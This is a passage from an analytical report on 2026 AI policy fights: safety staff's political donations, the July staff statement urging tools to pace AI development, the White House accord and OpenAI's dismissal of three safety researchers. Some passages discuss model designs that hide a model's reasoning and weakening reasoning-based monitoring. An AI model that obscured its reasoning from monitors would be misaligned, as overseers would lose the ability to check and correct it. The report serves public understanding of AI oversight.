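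Both organisations rejected this account. Leading the Future said neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted at the start but was no longer involved. Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman, which would make both denials literally true. His texts would still show that someone inside the network thought of Brockman's gift as the company's. Brockman had encouraged this view in February, when he told WIRED that his political donations, which also included $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump, served OpenAI's mission.

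The network's positions also changed along with OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 on 28 May, shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, although it had spent millions against Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both laws. This is consistent with OpenAI having influenced Leading the Future, but OpenAI and the network could also have been responding to the same change in public opinion.

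Brockman then stopped giving. On about 11 June he told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had no plans to donate more. The New York Times obtained the message in September, and Stan (2026) then described it in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely credited the employees with forcing the decision, and Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

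The dates make the employees' role less certain. Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of March, well before the meeting with Lehane. Earlier complaints might explain the delay, or Brockman might already have had doubts about the group's spending, since he said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of its choices. His Slack message is fairly good evidence that staff objections mattered to him by June, though he had reason to stress them when writing to the people who had objected.

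Researchers at AI companies have more power over executives than most employees do, because they are scarce and competitors want to hire them. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*) that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI toward supporting state laws. OpenAI replied that it welcomed internal debate but based its policy positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said executives were also responding to the public backlash and to safety incidents. Because all these pressures pushed in the same direction in 2026, Brockman's retreat does not show how much staff could have achieved alone.

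### The Bores race and the November results

The two camps spent the most on the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In total, Public First and the other groups that wanted stricter rules spent more than $19 million for Bores. He narrowly lost to Micah Lasher.

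Lasher's win was hardly a victory for light regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* pointed out that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that Leading the Future had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before the attacks began. Encode favours regulation, so Calvin had a reason to say this, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

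After that race the AI super PACs became more cautious. The two largest networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on Bores. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future was spending mostly on safe seats. That month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

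The November results mostly proved him right. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans backed by either camp in the closest races also lost.

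AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combined their spending with the cryptocurrency industry's and found that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. These results make it harder for an AI executive to frighten members of Congress with a super PAC. They are weak evidence of whether voters shared the safety researchers' views on AI law, because data centres and the parties' general popularity affected the same races.

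### Who gives, and why

Like the signatories of the SB 1047 letter, donors are not a random sample of employees, so their gifts are much better evidence of their own views than of their colleagues'. The 17 OpenAI employees who gave to Wiener would have made up only 1% of the company's workforce even in 2024. Many of the others may care about AI rules but dislike politics, or prefer to keep their names out of public records. Some could not have given because US law forbids donations by foreigners who are not permanent residents.

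It is also hard to tell why someone gave to a candidate. Wiener is well known in San Francisco for his work on housing, and some of his donors may have cared more about that than about AI. Gifts to Guardrails Alliance are easier to interpret, since the group exists largely to support stricter AI rules and oppose Leading the Future.

The donors may also have given up less than the sums suggest. Employees of AI companies often earn several hundred thousand dollars a year and sometimes millions, and company shares have made some of them much richer. Transformer reported that many had pledged to give away much of their money, partly under the influence of effective altruism, a movement to direct time and money to where they do the most good. For someone who has made that pledge, a political donation still shows what they think is important, but it replaces a gift to charity rather than personal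 spending.

The donors did not necessarily put their jobs at risk. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that their talents were hard to replace and that they presumably had job security. OpenAI had also told employees in writing that they could donate as they liked. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, took the donations as a sign that staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly. Even so, an employee who publicly funds a campaign against the company's president takes more risk than one who agrees with him.

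At Anthropic, the company, its chief executive and its staff all supported the same side. Anthropic says that its employees donate as private citizens, and the gifts may reflect a shared conviction that AI needs stricter rules. Critics can equally read them as support for the company's commercial interests, since many of the donors own part of it. Bores's opponents made a similar argument during the primary, accusing him of being beholden to billionaires because Public First supported him.

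OpenAI's donors gave to the same candidates without the same encouragement from their leadership. Their company had opposed Wiener's bill, and its president was paying to defeat Bores, so conviction is enough to motivate gifts like these. The donors at both companies also belonged to overlapping social circles. Bores and Wiener received money from people at several AI safety organisations, and users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, had urged one another to support specific candidates. Membership of that community may explain the donations better than where the donors worked.

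That weakens the commercial explanation for the Anthropic employees' gifts, but it leaves open why the company gave $40 million. Gifts from Anthropic researchers to oppose the rules their company wants, the reverse of OpenAI's case, would be more revealing. Neither Mission Local nor Transformer named anyone at Anthropic who had given to Leading the Future.

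## The July 2026 staff statement on slowing AI development

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a possible slowdown in AI development. They did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within about a day, so on this occasion staff and companies gave the government the same advice.

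A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, which Sam Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The tools would have to let outsiders check that every company had slowed down, since no company would trust its rivals' word. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories. He said they did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to arrange one later with a third party's support (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

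### Who signed

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, took slightly later counts of each company's signatories and divided them by the number of people on LinkedIn who named that company as their employer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Trask's results, shown in the last column.

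| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories | Rough share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The figure for Google is the least reliable. Trask divided the number of Google signatories by about 10,200 people, far fewer than Google employs, so he probably counted only Google DeepMind's staff. But some signatories worked elsewhere in Google, including its cloud business, so the share at DeepMind must have been lower.

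More people signed over the following days. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence. The only conspicuous absence Mowshowitz noticed among the large American developers was Elon Musk's xAI.

Many of the signatories were senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's vice president for AI safety. Other signatories included recruiters, salespeople and engineers who build the products that a slowdown would delay. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that it seemed "prudent to have the ability to slow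 down deliberately".

Some signatories had also taken part in earlier disputes, so the disputes over SB 1047, election money and pacing are not independent samples of what safety researchers think. William Saunders, who criticised OpenAI over SB 1047, signed as an employee of Anthropic. All four OpenAI safety staff whom journalists had identified as donors to Guardrails Alliance also signed, as did three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

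On the first day, 267 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may have wanted to avoid attention online. Those who signed before publication may not have known that their company would endorse the statement.

The participation rates show that little can be inferred from the fact that someone did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive signed and the company publicly approved, yet about 90% of its staff had not signed by the evening of the first day. It is very unlikely that most of them were afraid to agree with their chief executive. They may have been busy, unconvinced or unaware of the statement.

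### What the companies endorsed

Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the same need. OpenAI endorsed the petition more guardedly. The company said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Both companies had taken similar positions before their staff did. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that democratic governments, rather than any one lab or company, should decide the pace of AI innovation. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, quoted Anthropic's view that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but could make everyone less safe if it "simply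 lets the least cautious actors catch up".

Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the initiative, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's general counsel a year earlier.

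This makes the statement poor evidence for deciding which account explains what safety researchers say. Researchers who want stricter rules would sign it, but so would those who follow their employer's line, and a company that hoped to control its industry would lose nothing by endorsing it. The high signing rate at Anthropic fits the selection account, since the company attracts people who worry about AI's dangers, but its employees also had the clearest signal from leadership that signing was welcome.

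### Why a company might want a limit on everyone

A company can sincerely want a rule that it would be foolish to follow alone. Suppose two equal companies will earn $20 billion between them, and each is deciding whether to race ahead or slow down. If both make the same choice, each earns $10 billion. If only one races, it earns $16 billion and the other earns $4 billion.

Racing also makes a disaster more likely. Suppose a disaster would cost each company $40 billion, and its probability is 15% if both race, 10% if one does and 5% if neither does. When both race, each can expect $4 billion, which is $10 billion minus 15% of $40 billion. The other results are calculated the same way.

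| Expected profit, in billions | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A: $4, B: $4 | A: $12, B: $0 |
| **A slows down** | A: $0, B: $12 | A: $8, B: $8 |

If B races, A does better by racing too, because it expects $4 billion instead of nothing. If B slows down, A still does better by racing, because it expects $12 billion instead of $8 billion. B faces the same choice, so both race and expect $4 billion each, although each would have expected $8 billion if both had slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

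A $5 billion fine for racing would solve the problem, because a company that raced while the other slowed down would expect $7 billion, less than the $8 billion it would get by obeying. Each company would gain $4 billion if the rule bound both of them, but lose $4 billion if it alone were bound.

The table leaves out everyone else's losses. A disaster that cost two companies $80 billion might cost the public far more, so the public has a stronger reason to want the rule. But even a company that cared only about profit would want it, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements don't show that either company put safety ahead of money.

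### How this differs from a moat

If a licensing rule drove B from the market, A could take the whole $20 billion and B would get nothing, whereas a limit on both companies would benefit B as much as A. One way to tell whether A wants a shared limit or wants to shut B out is to ask whether A would still want the rule if B could comply just as easily. A would still want it only if it wanted a shared limit.

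The distinction is less clear once some companies are ahead of others. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a measure of ability and a follower's scores 80. Without a limit, the leader would gain 20 points in the next year and the follower 40, and both would reach 120. If a rule limited every company to 10 points a year, the leader would stay 20 points ahead while the rule lasted. If a rule instead set a ceiling of 120 for everyone, the follower could still catch up. A speed limit can therefore protect the leader even though it applies equally to all. The signatories did not specify what kind of limit they meant.

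Critics quickly charged that a slowdown would protect the leading labs from competitors. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, called it outrageous that the country's two leading labs wanted the government to promote limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Some signatories shared the concern. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "conflicted" because he firmly opposed regulatory capture.

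A week later, small developers had a more immediate reason to complain. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public could not see the framework and that smaller labs were unhappy. Even if the rules are fair, a company that helped negotiate them and knows what they say has an advantage over one that must guess.

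### Could the companies simply stop?

According to The AI Daily Brief, critics most often said the signatories were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, summed up the request as a plea for the government to stop the signatories' own work.

The reply is fairly strong for an ordinary employee. An engineer who resigns gives up a salary and leaves the work to a colleague. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rival, as the table shows, and may leave the most powerful models with someone less careful. The reply is weaker for Amodei or Pachocki, who had the authority to do more than sign. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that people in their position could have proposed a date, a first draft of the criteria or a coalition. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in his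 comment that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that the danger had become so great that it was irrational for anyone at a frontier lab to keep making models more capable, whatever the others did. He therefore rejected the idea that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma (Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). He added that this conclusion depended on how dangerous the situation was.

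Changing one number in the example shows what he meant. If a disaster would cost each company $200 billion instead of $40 billion, a company that slows down lowers its expected loss by $10 billion, because the probability of disaster falls by five percentage points, and still gives up only $6 billion in sales. Each company should then slow down even if the other keeps racing. With these sales figures and probabilities, slowing down alone makes financial sense once a disaster would cost the company more than $120 billion. So a company that says it can't afford to stop alone is also implying something about how much it expects to lose in a disaster, or how much its own restraint would reduce the risk.

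Antitrust law gives the companies a better excuse for not slowing down. Rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if their purpose is safety. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who both signed, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, suggested an industry agreement under the Defense Production Act, with narrow antitrust exemptions for sharing safety practices and coordinating delays. This would need far less government help than an international system would. Antitrust law also wouldn't stop one company from slowing down on its own.

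Others thought the statement was about profit. The AI Daily Brief predicted that people outside the industry would take "competitive pressure" to mean that the companies did not want to stop making money while everyone else continued. The payoff table partly supports this reading, since a shared limit would double each company's expected profit. But the same limit would cut the chance of a disaster from 15% to 5%, so a profitable rule could also be a good one. The signatories lacked evidence that they would accept a loss for safety. OpenAI's partial pause in training after the Hugging Face hack is some evidence of this, though continuing might have led to an even larger loss.

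### What the agreed wording left out

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, reviewed the statement clause by clause. He welcomed its warning that AI research might accelerate out of control but thought the rest was too mild. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it presented AI as a good thing that needed a little care. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a signatory might mean the end of humanity while a reader might think of models that hack companies. He wanted the statement to say that society might need to stop before automated research accelerated out of control.

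Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the wording. He thought many signatories would not have signed if the statement had used the word "stop", and that it went about as far as it could without losing signatories. Soares saw the phrase about building on existing work to monitor models as an attempt to look in control, while Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House.

The signatories' comments give some idea of what the compromise removed. Seventy signatories had commented publicly by the end of the first day, all in a personal capacity.

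| Signatory | Employer and work | View |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | OpenAI, technical staff | "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI, preparing for misaligned AI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban |
| David Clyde | OpenAI, early-stage model training | Afraid of every path that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future |
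| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Binding oversight of development and deployment is needed now |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic, technical staff | The pace is not dangerous yet, but the option to slow down is worth having |
| Danny Sawyer | Google, frontier AI research | Pacing will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good without proper care |
| Dawn Song | Meta, vice president for AI research | Pacing is "heavy-handed" and may never be necessary |

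Gao and Carroll took much stricter positions than their employer, OpenAI. The company had endorsed preparing for a slowdown that might become necessary at some point, while Gao thought survival depended on one and Carroll was willing to consider a ban with no end date. An official who read only the agreed statement would not know that some of the OpenAI staff who signed it were asking for much more than the company was.

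However, the compromise left out some signatories' doubts as well as their fears. Song and Sawyer were more cautious about pacing than the statement suggests, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that any new governance tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Only 6% of the signatories commented, and people with strong opinions are more likely to comment. The comments therefore show how widely the signatories disagreed, but not what most of them wanted.

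Drake Thomas, a technical employee at Anthropic, explained why he endorsed such a mild letter despite roughly estimating a 40% chance that AI would lead to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. He thought the letter was probably close to the best that so many people could agree on. With more time, he wanted to see better ways to understand what happens inside models, much more research on controlling them, and a well-funded system of outside auditors.

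### Demands for an immediate agreement

Politicians soon asked the companies for more than the signatories had. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, demanding that they pause AI development. He described the July statement as a call for "a pause button" and reminded all three companies that they had promised to stop under certain conditions. Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement on 4 August and called for mandatory rules (Josh Gottheimer's office 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

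On 3 September the main sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) said that the companies should negotiate the terms together and let third parties verify compliance. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation.

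The proposal was a direct test of the July endorsements because it offered the companies the limit they said they lacked, one that would also bind their competitors. No frontier developer appears to have publicly accepted or rejected it. Federal antitrust law may be part of the reason, since state legislators can't exempt the companies from it. Chinese developers would also have had little reason to join an agreement that American companies negotiated among themselves.

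Three days later Pachocki went further than OpenAI had in July. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's website, he wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. He also wrote that one of OpenAI's main safety methods, reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, was becoming less reliable. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

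Pachocki also wanted companies' own safety policies to become widely mandated conditions for further development, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. This is close to the development licences that some OpenAI staff discussed in 2023. Pachocki is one of the company's most senior executives, so the essay is evidence of strict views near the top of OpenAI, but it is not a company position on any particular bill.

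In the essay, Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that the world would need them as a defence against dangerous ones. He warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. But the argument could justify racing at almost any level of risk, since more dangerous models would also create a greater need for defences.

On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days' work for every day that its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). It was aiming for a system that could do research with much less human direction by March 2028. The company was therefore speeding up the process that it had said the world might need to slow down. It had also begun releasing its Astra model on 3 September, the day of the lawmakers' demand, although it rated the model's cybersecurity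 risk as critical.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration did not take up the idea of pacing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the payoff table, China would be a third company that keeps racing whatever the other two agree. The signatories had asked for an international effort for this reason, but it could not begin without a government willing to negotiate.

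Instead, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI) (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is a voluntary plan for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Duball described it as a decision to stay with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

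The accord had no deadlines until December, when each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines concerns the speed of AI development or an agreement with other countries.

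### Did the companies act on their endorsements?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had promised to slow down alone, so they weren't hypocritical to keep developing their models. It is fairer to ask whether they helped build the tools they had endorsed. Enforcing any limit would require outsiders who could check what a company was training and how fast it was progressing, so a company's attitude to mandatory audits is a good test of whether it has helped.

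OpenAI's record is mixed by that test. It supported annual audits in Illinois before the July statement and agreed to hire an auditor under the White House accord. But in September, New York Assembly member Alex Bores, who signed the lawmakers' demand, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, to require outside audits. Bores had reason to be hostile, since OpenAI's president had helped fund the campaign against him. But his complaint fits the company's stated preference for leaving highly technical reviews to the federal government, which had not made them mandatory.

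OpenAI's staffing also indicates its priorities. Yonadav Shavit, who contributed to the 2023 licensing paper and now works at the OpenAI Foundation, said in August that, as far as he knew, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to keep self-improving AI under control. He said the company had long discussed moving more people to this work but had not done so. OpenAI could have moved them without waiting for a treaty, a law or its competitors.

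Anthropic's lobbying matched its endorsement more closely. It backed the Massachusetts audit proposal, and in November Amodei asked for legislation to control the pace of frontier development. But Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned in September, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best.

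## What safety staff may tell outsiders, and what it can cost them

An employer can change the advice officials receive even if its researchers' views stay the same, because it decides which findings they may share and whom it keeps on staff. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The employees said they had been doing their jobs, which included talking to outside safety organisations.

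### The October 2026 dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI institute before she joined OpenAI's safety staff.

In a public post on 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had also told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI did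 not say publicly what the violations were.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised a later Wall Street Journal report on the background. In September, an article had described the design of OpenAI's Astra model as improving performance but making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages.

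OpenAI had good reasons to worry about leaks. A competitor could save a lot of money by learning how Astra worked, and a few weeks earlier police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Disappearing messages also make it impossible for an employer to check what an employee disclosed, although many people use them for ordinary privacy.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and said they did not know who had. They wrote that the article had harmed their work because they were trying to get companies to agree on limits for designs that people cannot monitor. The table combines the letter with what each researcher said on social media.

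| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, as the researcher describes it | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
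| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and believed that senior leaders supported the work |

Balesni also wrote that OpenAI had dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. His work did conflict with one of those interests, because OpenAI might have had to give up some of Astra's performance if companies agreed not to use designs that hide a model's reasoning. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly said that he too wanted to prevent a race toward such designs.

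The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee can break a rule about sharing information while trying to do the job well, particularly when the rules are changing. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against staff who annoy it. The best evidence of whether OpenAI did this would be how it treated employees who shared similar details with a customer or supplier.

### What OpenAI and the researchers have not explained

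Nobody outside the dispute knows what information the three researchers shared, which written policies covered it, or whether Greenblatt learned anything that could help a competitor. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They did not mention Greenblatt or Signal in their letter, but they wrote it before the press reported those details. They mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

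On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Sam Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November.

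In the House letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. If the lawmakers are right, Congress learned of the staff's internal warnings from a newspaper rather than from the company.

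No one has reported that Korbak, Wang or Balesni lost their jobs for advising a government. The case matters for such advice because officials rely on evaluators like METR, and evaluators rely on company staff to explain what they are evaluating. State whistleblower laws offer little help here, since they protect reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not conversations with a researcher at a nonprofit.

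The three said that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Their claim about fear is plausible but hard to check, because frightened employees are unlikely to talk to a journalist. A vague rule may silence more people than a strict one. Employees who are forbidden to discuss model designs can still talk about test results, but those who don't know what the company forbids are safest saying nothing.

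In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Outsiders could not judge that case either, since the document was not public.

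Confidentiality also weakens the warnings staff do give. In a June 2024 open letter calling for whistleblower protection, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. An official reading the letter could not tell whether the signatories were withholding alarming details or had few to give.

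### Review before publication

Most advice never leads to a dismissal. At a large AI company, a researcher who wants to publish a paper usually needs approval, and reviewers may include managers, lawyers, security staff and the communications department. They can legitimately check for trade secrets, customers' data or instructions that would help someone build a weapon, but they may also notice findings that would embarrass the company.

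A company's review of papers before publication can mislead officials even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers write ten papers, and five report a serious risk while five do not. Reviewers approve all five reassuring papers but only two of the worrying ones. A legislator's aide who reads everything the company publishes will see five reassuring papers and two worrying ones, although the researchers' results were evenly divided.

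Miles Brundage said he left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because of its limits on publishing. He had been its senior adviser on AGI readiness and assessed whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In a public post, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but they had become too much for him.

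Brundage also said he wanted to be less biased. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there, and thought people were right to question industry's policy ideas because of the financial conflicts of interest. His admission is useful because he had co-written the 2023 paper on licensing and had tried for years to overcome this problem. He did not say that OpenAI had made him publish anything he thought was false. In January 2026 he launched a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

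Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In December, WIRED reported that he had described a growing tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate in a parting message to colleagues. The magazine's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. OpenAI disputed this and said it had expanded its economic research. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was bringing the technology into the world.

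Cunningham studied jobs rather than catastrophic risks, so his experience may not match that of safety researchers. But the commercial motive is similar, because a study predicting that AI will eliminate many jobs gives legislators a reason to tax or restrict AI, just as a study of biological risk gives them a reason to require testing. Kwon's reply has some merit, since a company can do more about a problem than describe it. But officials still need the description to know how large the problem is.

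Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, restricts publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. Former and current staff told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. DeepMind denied blocking security research. If the staff were right, the review process also kept officials from learning about weaknesses in another company's product.

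### Reorganising the safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized its safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* covers most of the changes below.

| Team | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Researched how to control AI much more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advised on preparing for very capable AI | Closed in October 2024 when Brundage left |
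| Mission Alignment | Promoted the company's mission of benefiting humanity | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 |
| Safety Systems | Ran alignment, safeguards and tests of dangerous abilities | OpenAI merged it into a joint research and safety organisation in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessed catastrophic risks from new models | OpenAI divided the work by subject in 2026 but denies disbanding the team |

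These changes were less alike than the teams' names make them look. The Mission Alignment team had only seven employees, all of whom moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Superalignment was a major research programme to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power.

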